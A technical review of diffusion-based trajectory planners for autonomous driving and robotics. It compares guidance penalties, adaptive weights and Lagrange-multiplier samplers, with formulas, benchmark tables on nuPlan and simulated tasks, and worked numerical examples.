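The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and eps is a small number that prevents division by zero. The distance $r$ sets where the penalty begins to act, and $\omega_c$ sets how steeply it rises. Before the division, the penalty pushes one pair of boxes apart with strength $(e^u-1)/r$. With $r=2$ metres and $\omega_c=2$, chosen here for illustration, the strength is zero at gaps of 2 metres or more, 0.32 at a gap of 1.5 metres, 1.7 at a gap of 0.5 metres and 5.6 at an overlap of 0.5 metres.

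As printed, the first fraction divides by the number of pairs that do not overlap, which can reach 800 (ten neighbours at 80 points each). If a plan passes half a metre from a parked car for one second, each of those ten points gets a push of $1.7/800$. If the plan instead overlaps the car by half a metre for the same time, each point gets $5.6/10$, more than 250 times as much. The penalty would then have little effect on near misses and increase abruptly at predicted contact. Zheng and colleagues recommend averaging over only the points that contribute to the cost, so their software may divide by a smaller number.

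The gradient as printed also covers the whole array, including the neighbours' rows. Guidance could therefore lower the penalty by changing the forecast so that the other car gives way, without changing the ego vehicle's plan. An implementation can prevent this by holding the neighbours' rows fixed during the gradient step.

Three more penalties cover leaving the road, discomfort and speed. The road penalty uses a precomputed map to measure how far each point lies outside the drivable area. The comfort penalty squares the amount by which jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, exceeds a limit. The printed formula reverses the subtraction, which would penalise smooth driving, but the description makes the intention clear. The speed penalty pulls the plan's average speed towards a target range. Zheng and colleagues advise controlling speed and acceleration by adjusting positions, for example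 by shortening the trajectory to slow the car, because this gives steadier gradients.

The designer can add any of these penalties together, each with its own weight. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, collision guidance alone makes the ego vehicle drive off the road to avoid a car approaching from behind. With the road penalty added, it stays on the road and still avoids the car. Each penalty protects only against what it measures, so a designer has to anticipate what else unsafe the plan might do to reduce it.

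### Scores with and without post-processing

Zheng and colleagues tested the planner on three selections of nuPlan scenarios. They also tested it with an existing post-processing module. The module makes shifted versions of the planned trajectory, scores them as the rule-based planner PDM-Closed does, and selects the best one to drive.

| Test set and traffic | Diffusion Planner | With post-processing | PDM-Closed |
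|---|---|---|---|
| Val14, replayed | 89.87 | 94.26 | 92.84 |
| Val14, reactive | 82.80 | 92.90 | 92.12 |
| Test14, replayed | 89.19 | 94.80 | 90.05 |
| Test14, reactive | 82.93 | 91.75 | 91.63 |
| Test14-hard, replayed | 75.99 | 78.87 | 65.08 |
| Test14-hard, reactive | 69.22 | 82.00 | 75.19 |

Without post-processing, Diffusion Planner scores below PDM-Closed in five of the six settings. The exception is Test14-hard with replayed traffic, and researchers built that set from scenarios that are hard for PDM-Closed. Post-processing adds 3 to 6 points in replayed traffic and 9 to 13 in reactive traffic, which puts Diffusion Planner above PDM-Closed in all six settings. Part of that gain may come from the post-processing module's scoring rule, which resembles nuPlan's.

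Zheng and colleagues almost certainly obtained these scores without guidance. Their published settings include a sampling temperature, a noise schedule and ten denoising steps but no guidance weight, and they add guidance to the trained model only in case studies. Pal and colleagues later retrained the planner to compare network designs, and without guidance it came within 0.7 points of all six scores.

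Newer planners score higher than Diffusion Planner. For example, the diffusion planner *ExecDiffuser* (2026) averages 85.62 over the same six settings, compared with 81.60 for Diffusion Planner and 84.49 for PDM-Closed.

The delivery vehicle, a small autonomous van from the Chinese company Haomo.AI, is 2.34 metres long, less than half the length of the nuPlan car. On data from this van, Diffusion Planner scored 92.08, just ahead of PlanTF, another imitation planner, at 90.89 and far ahead of PDM-Closed. Diffusion Planner's collision score was 96.00 out of 100, so at least 4 per cent of its drives contained an at-fault collision.

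### The evidence for guidance itself

Zheng and colleagues support guidance with examples. In one, they withheld the speed limits from the planner and set a target of 10 to 14 metres per second, and the car's speed came close to that range. In others, the car had a safety incident without guidance but not with it, starting from the same place. These examples show that guidance can change a plan in the intended direction. Because Zheng and colleagues chose the scenes, the examples don't show how often guidance helps or causes a new problem.

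Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *G2DP*, added distance penalties like those of Zheng and colleagues to their own diffusion planner and tested it on Test14-hard with replayed traffic. They used the neighbours' recorded future paths instead of forecasts, so forecasting errors could not affect the result. The collision score rose only from 89.24 to 89.88, while comfort fell from 93.38 to 83.25 and the overall score from 76.70 to 74.74. Yu and colleagues infer that penalties based on single vehicles cause abrupt late manoeuvres.

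Their test is only indirect evidence about Diffusion Planner, because their network plans only the ego vehicle's path, and for three seconds instead of eight. They also report a search over weights for their own penalty but none for the distance penalty, and a better weight for the latter might have done less harm to comfort. Still, the method barely reduced collisions even with perfect knowledge of the other cars' movements, which should have favoured it.

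Yu and colleagues' own penalty worked better. A second network predicts how likely each 25-centimetre cell of the road is to be occupied at each future moment. The penalty adds up those probabilities under the car's outline, together with a smaller term for progress along the route. The collision score rose to 92.83 and the overall score to 80.05. This suggests that the weakness lies at least partly in the distance penalty, and that guidance can help.

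The weight still had to be found by trial and error. On Test14-hard with reactive traffic, Yu and colleagues got the best score by applying guidance with a weight of 0.5 in the last two of the ten denoising steps. A weight of 0.2 helped less, and weights of 0.8 or more tended to lower the score. Starting the guidance earlier did not help and sometimes lowered the score.

Ku and Lyu tested classifier guidance on the Val14 scenarios in which Diffusion Planner had collided. Guidance cut the collision rate from 100 to 74.29 per cent. Some of that drop may come from testing only scenes with earlier crashes, because a planner that starts from random noise will avoid some of those crashes on a second attempt. Ku and Lyu argue that handmade penalties often give no meaningful gradient and can disrupt the driving that the model learned. Their own method, PC-Diffuser, targets the crashes that remained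 under guidance.

Pal and colleagues instead used guidance to make a neighbouring vehicle dangerous, with penalties that steered it into cutting in front of the ego vehicle and braking. They doubled the denoising steps to 20 and concentrated them at low noise, because ten steps leave few chances to apply guidance. In 25 selected scenes, Diffusion Planner's at-fault collision rate rose from 4 to 23 per cent. In the cut-in and braking scenes, the planner braked without steering to avoid the other car. Guidance can clearly change a trajectory a great deal when the result does not have to be comfortable or safe.

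### Guidance or rules

Zheng and colleagues prefer guidance to rule-based refinement. They argue that guidance improves the model's own output, while refinement takes much human effort and its rules adapt poorly to new traffic. They also compare guidance with adding safety terms to the training loss, where the terms conflict with one another and designers cannot easily change the planner's behaviour afterwards. With guidance, designers can add, remove or combine penalties after training.

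The delivery-vehicle data give this argument some support. Post-processing with rules designed for nuPlan lowered the score of PLUTO, another learned planner, from 87.77 to 83.49, which shows that rules can transfer badly. But it raised the score of GameFormer, a weaker learned planner, from 22.41 to 51.35. Zheng and colleagues did not test their own planner with either post-processing or guidance on this data, so the results don't show whether guidance transfers better.

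On nuPlan, the evidence favours rule-based planners. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, tested a textbook method that samples smooth curves along the route and follows the lowest-cost curve with no predicted collisions. With reactive traffic, it scored 90.4 on Val14 and 79.3 on Test14-hard, against 82.8 and 69.2 for Diffusion Planner without post-processing. With replayed traffic, the two scored within a point of each other. Look tuned the method's costs on 84 nuPlan training scenarios, and nuPlan's exact positions and maps suit such planners.

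A better penalty may reduce the need for rule-based post-processing without raising the final score. On Test14-hard with reactive traffic, post-processing added 12.8 points to Diffusion Planner but only 4.1 to a version of Yu and colleagues' guided planner. Their final scores were almost the same, at 82.00 and 81.74 respectively.

### Weights that follow the scene

Pei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Stylized Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving via Diffusion Model*, compute the weights from the scene instead of fixing them in advance. Their SDD Planner has a collision penalty and a speed penalty, with weights

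$$w_c = a(t)\,e^{c/\sigma_c}\sum_i \frac{1}{d_i+\epsilon}\max\!\Big(0,\frac{v_i}{v_{\max}}\Big),$$

$$w_s = b(t)\min\!\Big(1,\frac{|\Delta v|}{v_{\text{des}}}\Big)\Big(1+\gamma e^{-\rho/\sigma_\rho}\Big).$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance to obstacle $i$, $v_i$ its relative speed, $c$ the road's curvature, $\Delta v$ the difference from the desired speed $v_{\text{des}}$, and $\rho$ the traffic density. The other symbols are constants, except $a(t)$ and $b(t)$, which shift priority from collisions to speed as denoising proceeds. The planner divides both weights by their sum, so a closer or faster obstacle gives the collision penalty a larger share. It then multiplies both by an overall strength that falls from 1.5 at the start of denoising to 0.3 at the end.

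Pei and colleagues report scores of 91.83 on Val14, 91.76 on Test14 and 80.32 on Test14-hard. When they fixed the weights at 0.6 for collisions and 0.4 for speed, the Val14 score fell to 80.70, which is below Diffusion Planner's score with no guidance. The experiment shows that badly chosen fixed weights hurt performance, but not that adaptive weights beat well-chosen fixed ones.

Pei and colleagues leave Diffusion Planner out of their nuPlan comparison and do not say which traffic mode they used, so SDD Planner's scores are hard to compare with Diffusion Planner's. If they used replayed traffic, SDD Planner beats plain Diffusion Planner on all three sets, but Diffusion Planner with post-processing beats SDD Planner on Val14 and Test14. SDD Planner also corrects its candidate trajectories and selects among them after sampling, so guidance alone does not explain its scores.

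Some of the numbers also look wrong. The five Val14 sub-scores that Pei and colleagues give for GameFormer are identical to those Zheng and colleagues measured on the delivery-vehicle data. Four of the five sub-scores they give for SDD Planner match Diffusion Planner's on the delivery-vehicle data, and the fifth is 90.79 rather than 91.00. Matches like these across two different sets of drives are very unlikely to be chance, so the Val14 results are weak evidence until someone explains the matches.

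The formulas also have gaps. A car travelling alongside at the same speed has zero relative speed, so it adds nothing to the collision weight even when it is half a metre away. For the aggressive driving style, the desired speed is 1.1 times the speed limit, so the speed penalty pushes the car to exceed the limit. Pei and colleagues also apply the strongest guidance early, reasoning that the first steps determine the broad shape of the plan, whereas Yu and colleagues found that late guidance works best. At the start of denoising, the trajectory is almost pure noise, so the distances that Pei and colleagues' formula measures from it are a poor guide to where the car will go.

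With adaptive weights, the constants inside the weight formulas have to be tuned by hand instead. Pei and colleagues searched for the best maximum weights and found that a maximum collision weight below 1.0 gave too little protection, while one above 1.4 constrained the trajectories too much. The weights also depend on distances and speeds, but not on whether the guided plan still breaks a limit. If a plan remains too close after one correction, the continued violation does not itself increase the weight, whereas it would increase a Lagrange multiplier.

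## Constrained Diffusers and Lagrange multipliers during sampling

*Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control* (Zhang, Zhao et al., NeurIPS 2025) replaces the fixed guidance weight with a Lagrange multiplier that it updates at every denoising step. It does this without changing the trained network, whereas DDM-Lag, a driving planner, uses multipliers during training. The paper tests the method on mazes, simulated robots and a rolling ball, not on driving, but the mathematics applies to any diffusion planner.

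### The nearest distribution that meets the limit

Let $p$ be the distribution of plans that the trained planner generates. Zhang and colleagues look for the distribution $q$ that stays closest to $p$ while meeting the limit on average:

$$q^* = \arg\min_q \; \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[g(x)] \le 0 .$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)=\mathbb{E}_q[\log(q/p)]$ measures, in nats, how far $q$ departs from $p$. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. A small divergence means the new plans still resemble the driving the planner learned.

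The Lagrangian adds the average violation to the divergence, multiplied by $\lambda$:

$$L(q,\lambda) = \mathrm{KL}(q\|p) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_q[g(x)] = \mathrm{KL}(q\|q_\lambda) - \log Z_\lambda ,$$

$$q_\lambda(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{-\lambda g(x)}}{Z_\lambda}, \qquad Z_\lambda = \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-\lambda g(x)}\big].$$

The term $\log Z_\lambda$ does not depend on $q$, and a divergence cannot be negative, so the best $q$ for a given $\lambda$ is $q_\lambda$. This distribution is $p$ tilted towards plans with smaller $g$. Perfect guidance with penalty $g$ and weight $\lambda$ would give the same distribution. The right $\lambda$ maximises $-\log Z_\lambda$.

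Zhang and colleagues take this formulation from *Constrained Sampling with Primal-Dual Langevin Monte Carlo* (Chamon, Karimi and Korba, 2024), which shows that the maximum of $-\log Z_\lambda$ equals the smallest possible divergence and that the tilted distribution at the maximizing $\lambda$ is the solution. This holds for a constraint function of any shape, provided that some distribution at a finite divergence from $p$ satisfies the constraint with strict inequality.

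Suppose that in one scene the smallest gap to the car ahead varies from plan to plan. It follows a normal distribution with a mean of 4 metres and a standard deviation of 2 metres, and a gap below zero means a collision. The limit is 5 metres, so $g(x) = 5 - x$. Tilting shifts the mean gap to $4+4\lambda$ metres and leaves the spread unchanged, and

$$-\log Z_\lambda = \lambda - 2\lambda^2 .$$

This expression peaks at $\lambda = 0.25$, where the mean gap is exactly 5 metres and the divergence is 0.125 nats. The share of plans that collide falls from 2.3 to 0.6 per cent, but half the plans still break the limit.

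The multiplier also measures how quickly the divergence grows as the limit gets stricter. At $\lambda=0.25$ per metre, raising the limit by 10 centimetres adds about 0.025 nats of divergence.

### Limits on the average and limits on every plan

For a limit that every plan must satisfy, Zhang and colleagues clip $g$ at zero and require $\mathbb{E}_q[\max(0,g(x))]\le 0$. The clipped function is never negative, so its average can be zero only if no plan breaks the limit. The table applies both kinds of limit to the gap example.

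| Distribution of plans | Mean gap | Below 5 m | Collisions | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained planner | 4.0 m | 69% | 2.3% | 0 |
| Average limit, $\lambda=0.25$ | 5.0 m | 50% | 0.6% | 0.125 |
| Clipped limit, $\lambda=1$ | 5.5 m | 37% | 0.02% | 0.39 |
| Clipped limit, $\lambda=10$ | 6.2 m | 5.5% | practically none | 1.06 |
| Every plan complies | 6.3 m | 0% | 0% | 1.18 |

Requiring every plan to meet the limit produces more than nine times as much divergence as requiring plans to meet it only on average. The stricter requirement excludes 69 per cent of the plans the planner would otherwise generate, including many that human drivers would consider normal.

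The middle rows show that clipping reduces collisions long before every plan complies. At $\lambda=1$ about one plan in 5,700 collides, compared with one in 160 under the average limit. To match that rate, the designer would have to raise the average limit to about 7.15 metres, which would shift the distribution of plans by 1.24 nats instead of 0.39. Clipping needs a smaller shift because it leaves plans with ample room unchanged and pushes hardest on the worst ones.

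But no finite multiplier achieves full compliance. The average of the clipped function stays above zero for every $\lambda$, so the dual update raises $\lambda$ indefinitely. In the example, 0.6 per cent of plans would still break the limit at $\lambda=100$. No distribution can meet the clipped limit with any margin, so Chamon and colleagues' condition for a finite multiplier fails.

Chamon and colleagues saw something similar when they sampled from a two-dimensional normal distribution restricted to a disc that lay mostly in the distribution's tail. They allowed an average violation of 0.001 to keep the problem solvable. The multiplier rose to around 250, and 1.8 per cent of the samples still fell outside the disc, mostly early in the run.

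Zhang and colleagues also suggest a smooth substitute for the clipped function, $g/(1+e^{-g})$, for cases that need a gradient everywhere. This function is negative when $g$ is negative, so good plans can again offset bad ones. In the earlier example, nine plans have $g=-0.5$ and one, which touches another car, has $g=+1$. The substitute averages $-0.097$ over these ten plans, so the set passes. Multiplying $g$ by a large constant first would shrink this error but make the function bend more sharply.

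### Three samplers

Zhang and colleagues treat denoising as a form of Langevin sampling, which repeatedly moves a sample along the score and adds a little noise. The denoising step index $t$ counts down to zero, $\beta_t$ sets the size of each step, and $z_t$ is fresh noise. They propose three ways to add a constraint.

The projected sampler takes an ordinary denoising step and then moves the result to the nearest trajectory in the permitted set $\mathcal{C}$:

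$$x_{t-1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{C}}\Big(x_t + \tfrac{\beta_t}{2}\nabla\log p(x_t) + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,z_t\Big).$$

Zhang and colleagues adapt this projection method from *Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models* (2024). It enforces the limit on every trajectory at every step, but finding the nearest permitted trajectory can take a separate optimisation each time. It also puts many plans exactly at the limit. If the planner in the gap example moved each unsafe plan to the nearest safe one, 69 per cent of its plans would have a gap of exactly 5 metres. In the disc experiment, projection put almost 25 per cent of samples in a thin ring at the edge that should have held 0.14 per cent. Such a planner would often drive with no margin beyond the limit, so any error in measuring the gap could lead it to violate the limit.

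The primal-dual sampler adds the constraint's gradient to the score and updates the multiplier after each step:

$$x_{t-1} = x_t + \tfrac{\beta_t}{2}\big(\nabla\log p(x_t) - \lambda_t\nabla g(x_t)\big) + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,z_t,$$

$$\lambda_{t-1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_t + \eta\,\mathbb{E}[g(x_t)]\big).$$

The number $\eta$ is the step size of the dual update. This sampler needs only a gradient, so it adds little computation.

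The augmented Lagrangian sampler adds a quadratic penalty $\frac{\rho}{2}\lVert\mathbb{E}[g(x)]+s\rVert^2$, where the slack variable $s\ge 0$ takes up any unused room below the limit:

$$s_t = \max\big(0,\; -\mathbb{E}[g(x_t)] - \lambda_t/\rho_t\big),$$

$$x_{t-1} = x_t + \tfrac{\beta_t}{2}\Big[\nabla\log p(x_t) - \big(\lambda_t+\rho_t(\mathbb{E}[g(x_t)]+s_t)\big)\nabla g(x_t)\Big] + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,z_t,$$

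$$\lambda_{t-1} = \lambda_t + \rho_t\big(\mathbb{E}[g(x_t)]+s_t\big).$$

The penalty weight $\rho_t$ grows by a constant factor at each step. Substituting $s_t$ shows that the coefficient of the constraint gradient in the trajectory update and the new multiplier both equal $\max(0,\lambda_t+\rho_t\mathbb{E}[g(x_t)])$. The current violation therefore affects the plan immediately, whereas in the primal-dual sampler it takes effect one step later.

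The guidance in Diffusion Planner measures the violation on the network's estimate of the clean trajectory, while both multiplier samplers measure it on the noisy trajectory $x_t$. Early in denoising, most of the violation they measure therefore comes from noise, but it still changes $\lambda$. In the examples that Zhang and colleagues plot, sampling looks much like ordinary denoising at first, and the violating points move out of the obstacles only near the end.

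Neither sampler can compute the average $\mathbb{E}[g(x_t)]$ exactly. In their analysis of the primal-dual method, Zhang and colleagues replace it with $g$ of the single current plan. Chamon and colleagues do the same and found no benefit from averaging over several samples in two experiments, but their runs were long. Their one-dimensional test, for example, used five million samples and discarded the first half. A planner runs for a few hundred steps at most, so a multiplier computed from a single plan depends on that plan's history and works more like an individual correction than a limit on the average.

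### How the multiplier finds its value

Suppose that in the gap example the plans settle fully into $q_\lambda$ after every update. The average of $g$ is then $1-4\lambda$, and the dual update becomes

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda+\eta(1-4\lambda)\big).$$

The correct value is 0.25, and the search starts from zero.

| Method | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 | Update 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
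| Dual update, $\eta=0.1$ | 0.100 | 0.160 | 0.196 | 0.218 |
| Dual update, $\eta=0.6$ | 0.600 | 0 | 0.600 | 0 |
| Augmented, $\rho=0.6$ | 0.176 | 0.228 | 0.244 | 0.248 |

With $\eta=0.1$, each update removes 40 per cent of the remaining error. A sampler that stops after four updates has a mean gap of 4.87 metres, so its plans still break the limit on average. With $\eta=0.01$, ten updates would bring the mean gap to only 4.34 metres.

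With a step size of 0.6, $\lambda$ never converges. The first update raises it to 0.6, which increases the mean gap to 6.4 metres. This leaves so much slack that the next update returns $\lambda$ to zero, and the cycle repeats.

The augmented version converges with the same value, 0.6, as its penalty weight. The penalty acts on the plans while they are still adjusting, and it weakens as the mean gap nears 5 metres. Each update changes the multiplier from $\lambda$ to $(\lambda+0.6)/3.4$, which removes about 70 per cent of its error.

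The samplers don't follow this exactly, because they move the trajectory only once per update. For the mean gap in the example, the primal-dual sampler settles only if $\eta$ is below 0.25. The augmented sampler still settles with $\rho=0.6$, as long as each move is small.

With multipliers, a designer no longer has to guess the final weight but has to choose a step size that suits the scene. If the plans in the example had a standard deviation of 4 metres instead of 2, the dual update would stop converging at a step of 0.125 instead of 0.5. Measuring the gap in centimetres would require a step 10,000 times smaller. Zhang and colleagues use steps ranging from 0.001 in their larger maze to 0.5 for a simulated swimmer. Still, a poor step size often does less harm than a poor fixed weight, because any step below the convergence threshold reaches the right multiplier if the sampler runs long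 enough.

Unstable multipliers are a known problem in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) traces this instability partly to poor early estimates of how unsafe an action will be. These make $\lambda$ drift or swing, and because $\lambda$ shapes the whole distribution of actions, the system can keep choosing high-reward but unsafe ones. The paper's remedy is also an augmented Lagrangian, whose quadratic term adds curvature near the safety limit and so smooths the gradients that steer denoising.

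Cheng and colleagues argue that the added term leaves the best policy unchanged. This holds exactly for a penalty on the average violation, because the penalty vanishes when the average meets the limit. A penalty on each plan's departure from the limit also narrows the spread of plans. In the gap example, a weight of 0.6 on every plan's squared distance from 5 metres would cut the standard deviation from 2 metres to 1.08, with a KL divergence of 0.38 nats from the original distribution. Almost no plan would collide, but the planner would also lose its long gaps. If the augmented sampler of Zhang and colleagues replaces the average with a single plan's value, it also narrows the spread.

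Zhang and colleagues add denoising steps to give the multiplier more time. They add 64 steps to the original 64 in the small maze, 200 to the original 256 in the large maze, and 100 to the original 200 in the control tasks. Diffusion Planner uses ten steps in total. Liang and colleagues measured the harm from using few steps on traffic data. They instead fine-tune the model on constraint violations in its own finished samples, although their sampler still computes constraint gradients.

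### A barrier between successive states

A plan that respects a limit at every point can still approach it too fast. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a discrete control barrier function. Let $h(x^\tau)$ be the safety margin at moment $\tau$ of road time, for example the distance to an obstacle minus the smallest distance allowed. They require

$$h(x^{\tau+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(x^\tau), \qquad 0<\alpha\le 1 .$$

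The margin may shrink by at most a fraction $\alpha$ from one time step to the next. With $\alpha=0.3$, a 10-metre margin can fall to 7 metres, then 4.9, then 3.4, but never below zero. With $\alpha=1$, the condition only requires the next margin to be non-negative. The right $\alpha$ depends on the length of the time step. At ten steps per second, $\alpha=0.3$ would let a car 10 metres from the limit approach it at 30 metres per second, so a car would need a much smaller value.

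The condition links points along the road, so it applies to the motion that the vehicle carries out. SafeDiffuser, an earlier method that Zhang and colleagues compare with their own, instead applies barrier functions across denoising steps. PC-Diffuser later applied barrier functions over time on the road in driving.

Each pair of successive states has its own multiplier, so a 100-point plan has about 100 of them. The multiplier for a pair pushes the later state away from the obstacle and pulls the earlier state towards it, because a smaller margin at the earlier state lowers the margin required at the later one. The pull is $1-\alpha$ times as strong as the push, which is 15 per cent at the $\alpha=0.85$ used for the simulated robots and 70 per cent at $\alpha=0.3$.

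The barrier argument chains the inequalities, so if the margin is non-negative now and every inequality holds, it stays non-negative to the end of the plan. Each inequality must hold for the particular plan that the vehicle follows. If the inequalities hold only on average over random plans, the argument shows only that the average margin stays non-negative, and half the plans could still have a negative margin.

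### What the theorem covers

Zhang and colleagues prove that, as the number of steps goes to infinity, the primal-dual updates converge to a local saddle point of the Lagrangian, and hence to a locally optimal solution that meets the limit on average. The proof requires the gradients of both $\log p$ and $g$ to change smoothly. It also requires step sizes that shrink over time, with the multiplier's step size shrinking faster than the trajectory's. Finally, it assumes that $p$ is a fixed distribution with a known score, whereas in diffusion sampling the distribution changes with the noise level and its score is only estimated.

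Real samplers meet few of these conditions. Zhang and colleagues list a single multiplier step for each test, and their longest run has 456 denoising steps. They acknowledge that they do not quantify how errors in the score affect violations and offer no guarantee for individual samples.

The convergence results of Chamon and colleagues are stronger but apply to easier cases. They require the tilted distribution to be well behaved, for instance with a single peak and a convex constraint function. When a planner can pass a crate on either side, its plans form two separate groups and the permitted region has a hole in it.

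For safety during execution, Zhang and colleagues also assume that an inverse dynamics model exists and that the system's inputs are unlimited. The inverse dynamics model takes two successive states and returns the action that leads from one to the other, and they train a neural network for this on the expert data. Unlimited inputs mean that the system can always carry out whatever action the plan needs, which is not true of a car. To stop from 20 metres per second within 5 metres, a car would have to brake at 40 metres per second squared, about four times the acceleration of gravity and several times what ordinary tyres allow. The planned states could therefore satisfy every barrier inequality while the real car hits the vehicle ahead. Zhang and colleagues suggest constraining the actions that the inverse model returns, but leave this to future work.

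They also assume that the constraint function $g$ is known, certain and differentiable. In traffic, $g$ depends on where other vehicles will be, so errors in forecasting their positions cause errors in the constraint.

### Results in mazes, simulated robots and a rolling ball

Zhang and colleagues averaged each result over ten random environments. In the mazes, a plan had to avoid obstacles absent from the training data. The Hopper and Swimmer tasks limited how fast one joint of a simulated robot could turn. In the ball task, a rolling ball had to avoid a second moving ball, and the planner extrapolated the second ball's future position from its current velocity.

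The table compares their samplers with the unconstrained planner Diffuser, a version of Diffuser that receives the constraint as an input, and SafeDiffuser. The violation figures for the maze and the robots are totals, so lower is better.

| Method | Large maze, planned | Hopper, planned | Hopper, executed | Swimmer, executed | Ball, violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 12.40 | 2.55 | 2.61 | 1.12 | 37.7% |
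| Conditional Diffuser | 1.65 | 1.06 | 1.38 | 1.00 | 33.1% |
| SafeDiffuser | 0 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 21.9% |
| Projected | 0 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 25.8% |
| Primal-dual | 0.069 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 2.2% |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.033 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 1.6% |

In the mazes, the multiplier methods removed more than 99 per cent of the violations. They increased the time per denoising step by 6 to 13 per cent in the small maze and by 27 to 32 per cent in the large one. Projection and SafeDiffuser removed all violations but took longer, and in Hopper each of their steps took more than 300 times as long as a primal-dual step.

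In Hopper, the plans from projection had no violations, but the robot still exceeded the limit during execution, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to errors in the inverse dynamics model and to randomness. In Swimmer and the ball task, the multiplier methods did much better than projection during execution, although their plans were slightly worse in Swimmer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the multiplier methods' plans stay closer to the expert data, where the inverse model is accurate.

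A test with a simulated robot hand removes that complication, because the plan consists of actions and needs no inverse model. The violation rate was zero with projection and 2.9 per cent with each multiplier method, compared with 74 per cent for Diffuser. This is the paper's clearest evidence that multipliers during sampling greatly reduce violations but do not eliminate them.

The barrier condition helped the multiplier methods less clearly than it helped SafeDiffuser. In Hopper, it cut SafeDiffuser's executed violations from 1.13 to 0.28, but the primal-dual sampler's only from 0.46 to 0.43, well within the margin of error. In the ball task, a stricter barrier made the multiplier methods worse. The primal-dual violation rate rose from 2.2 per cent at $\alpha=0.8$ to 10.4 per cent at $\alpha=0.3$, though a smaller $\alpha$ should be safer in theory. Zhang and colleagues think the stricter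 condition pushes plans away from the training data. The pull on the earlier state, which is stronger at low $\alpha$, may also contribute.

Zhang and colleagues also tested harder starting positions in the ball task. When the two balls started in contact, the violation rate was 67.5 per cent with the primal-dual sampler and 81.9 per cent with Diffuser. With a margin of 25 per cent of their combined radii, the rates were 18.9 and 69.2 per cent. The multiplier helps much less when a collision is already close, which is when a driver most needs it.

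In Hopper, a 25 per cent error in the inverse model's predicted actions raised the primal-dual sampler's executed violations to 1.19 and cut its reward, which measures task performance, from 3,551 to 1,446. Replanning less often also reduced reward in Swimmer, from 86.4 to 7.9 when the robot carried out two actions per plan instead of one.

The methods are also slow by driving standards. At 300 steps, one plan takes about 0.8 seconds in Hopper (0.0027 seconds a step) and about 4 seconds in the ball task (0.013 seconds a step). Diffusion Planner needs about 0.04 seconds per plan. The comparison is rough because Zhang and colleagues used a consumer graphics card and a different network, but a driving version would need far fewer steps, which would give the multiplier less time to settle.

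### Multipliers combined with projection

Some methods use multipliers to enforce a limit on each plan separately. Christopher, Cardei and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Generative Diffusion Models for Physically Grounded, Robust, and Safe Generation*, run an augmented Lagrangian inside every projection. At each denoising step, an inner loop looks for the trajectory $y$ nearest to the current one by minimising

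$$\lVert x_t-y\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\tilde\phi(y) + \tfrac{\mu}{2}\,\tilde\phi(y)^2,$$

where $\tilde\phi(y)$ is the size of the violation. The loop raises $\lambda$ and $\mu$ until the violation falls below a tolerance or the loop reaches its maximum number of rounds. Because $\lambda$ belongs to one trajectory, good plans cannot offset bad ones. The method provably finds the nearest permitted point when the permitted set is convex, which the free space around an obstacle is not.

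*Motion Planning with Model-Based Diffusion via Constraint Optimization and Adaptive Scheduling* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines soft multipliers with occasional hard projection. The planner uses known equations of motion instead of a trained network. At each denoising step, it draws a batch of candidate trajectories and takes the 90th percentile of their constraint violations. The multiplier grows while this percentile is high and decays once it falls within a tolerance. The planner also projects more candidates when violations persist and fewer otherwise.

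The percentile limit is a compromise between limiting the average and limiting every plan, but it ignores how badly the worst tenth of plans violate the constraint. In the gap example, the nearest distribution in which nine plans in ten comply is 0.77 nats from the original, and 0.33 per cent of its plans still collide. The clipped limit at $\lambda=1$ gives far fewer collisions at half that distance because it weights each violation by its size.

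He and colleagues tested the planner on two-dimensional maps with increasingly dense obstacles. The multipliers alone did worse in the tight maps, and He and colleagues conclude that soft penalties can stall there. With projection, every run reached the goal safely on the six easier levels, but only about half did on the four hardest. On a simulated seven-joint robot arm, the combined method succeeded every time, even with the largest obstacles, compared with 73 and 82 per cent for two other model-based planners. It took about three times as long to plan.

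## DDM-Lag and Lagrange multipliers during training

A Lagrange multiplier can also act during training, but it then cannot adapt to the scene the car is driving in. *DDM-Lag* (Liu, Hang and colleagues, 2024) is an early driving system of this kind. It combines a diffusion model with a Lagrangian and uses a feedback controller to adjust λ during training.

DDM-Lag generates driving commands for one moment at a time instead of a trajectory. In five denoising steps, it turns random noise into two numbers, one for steering and one for throttle or braking, and the car carries out those commands before the system generates the next pair. The network is a policy, a rule that gives an action, with some randomness, for each state of the world. A separate safety check would have to predict where the commands lead, because there is no planned path to inspect.

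### Reward, cost and a budget

Liu and colleagues treat driving as a constrained Markov decision process, a standard model from reinforcement learning. At each step $k$ of road time the car is in a state $s_k$ and takes an action $a_k$. It then receives a reward $R$ and a cost $C$ and moves to a new state. The policy $\pi$ should solve

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d,$$

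$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k R(s_k,a_k)\Big],\qquad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k C(s_k,a_k)\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, here 0.99, makes later events count for less. The constraint is in expectation, so the budget $d$ caps the total cost averaged over starting states, the movements of other traffic and the policy's randomness.

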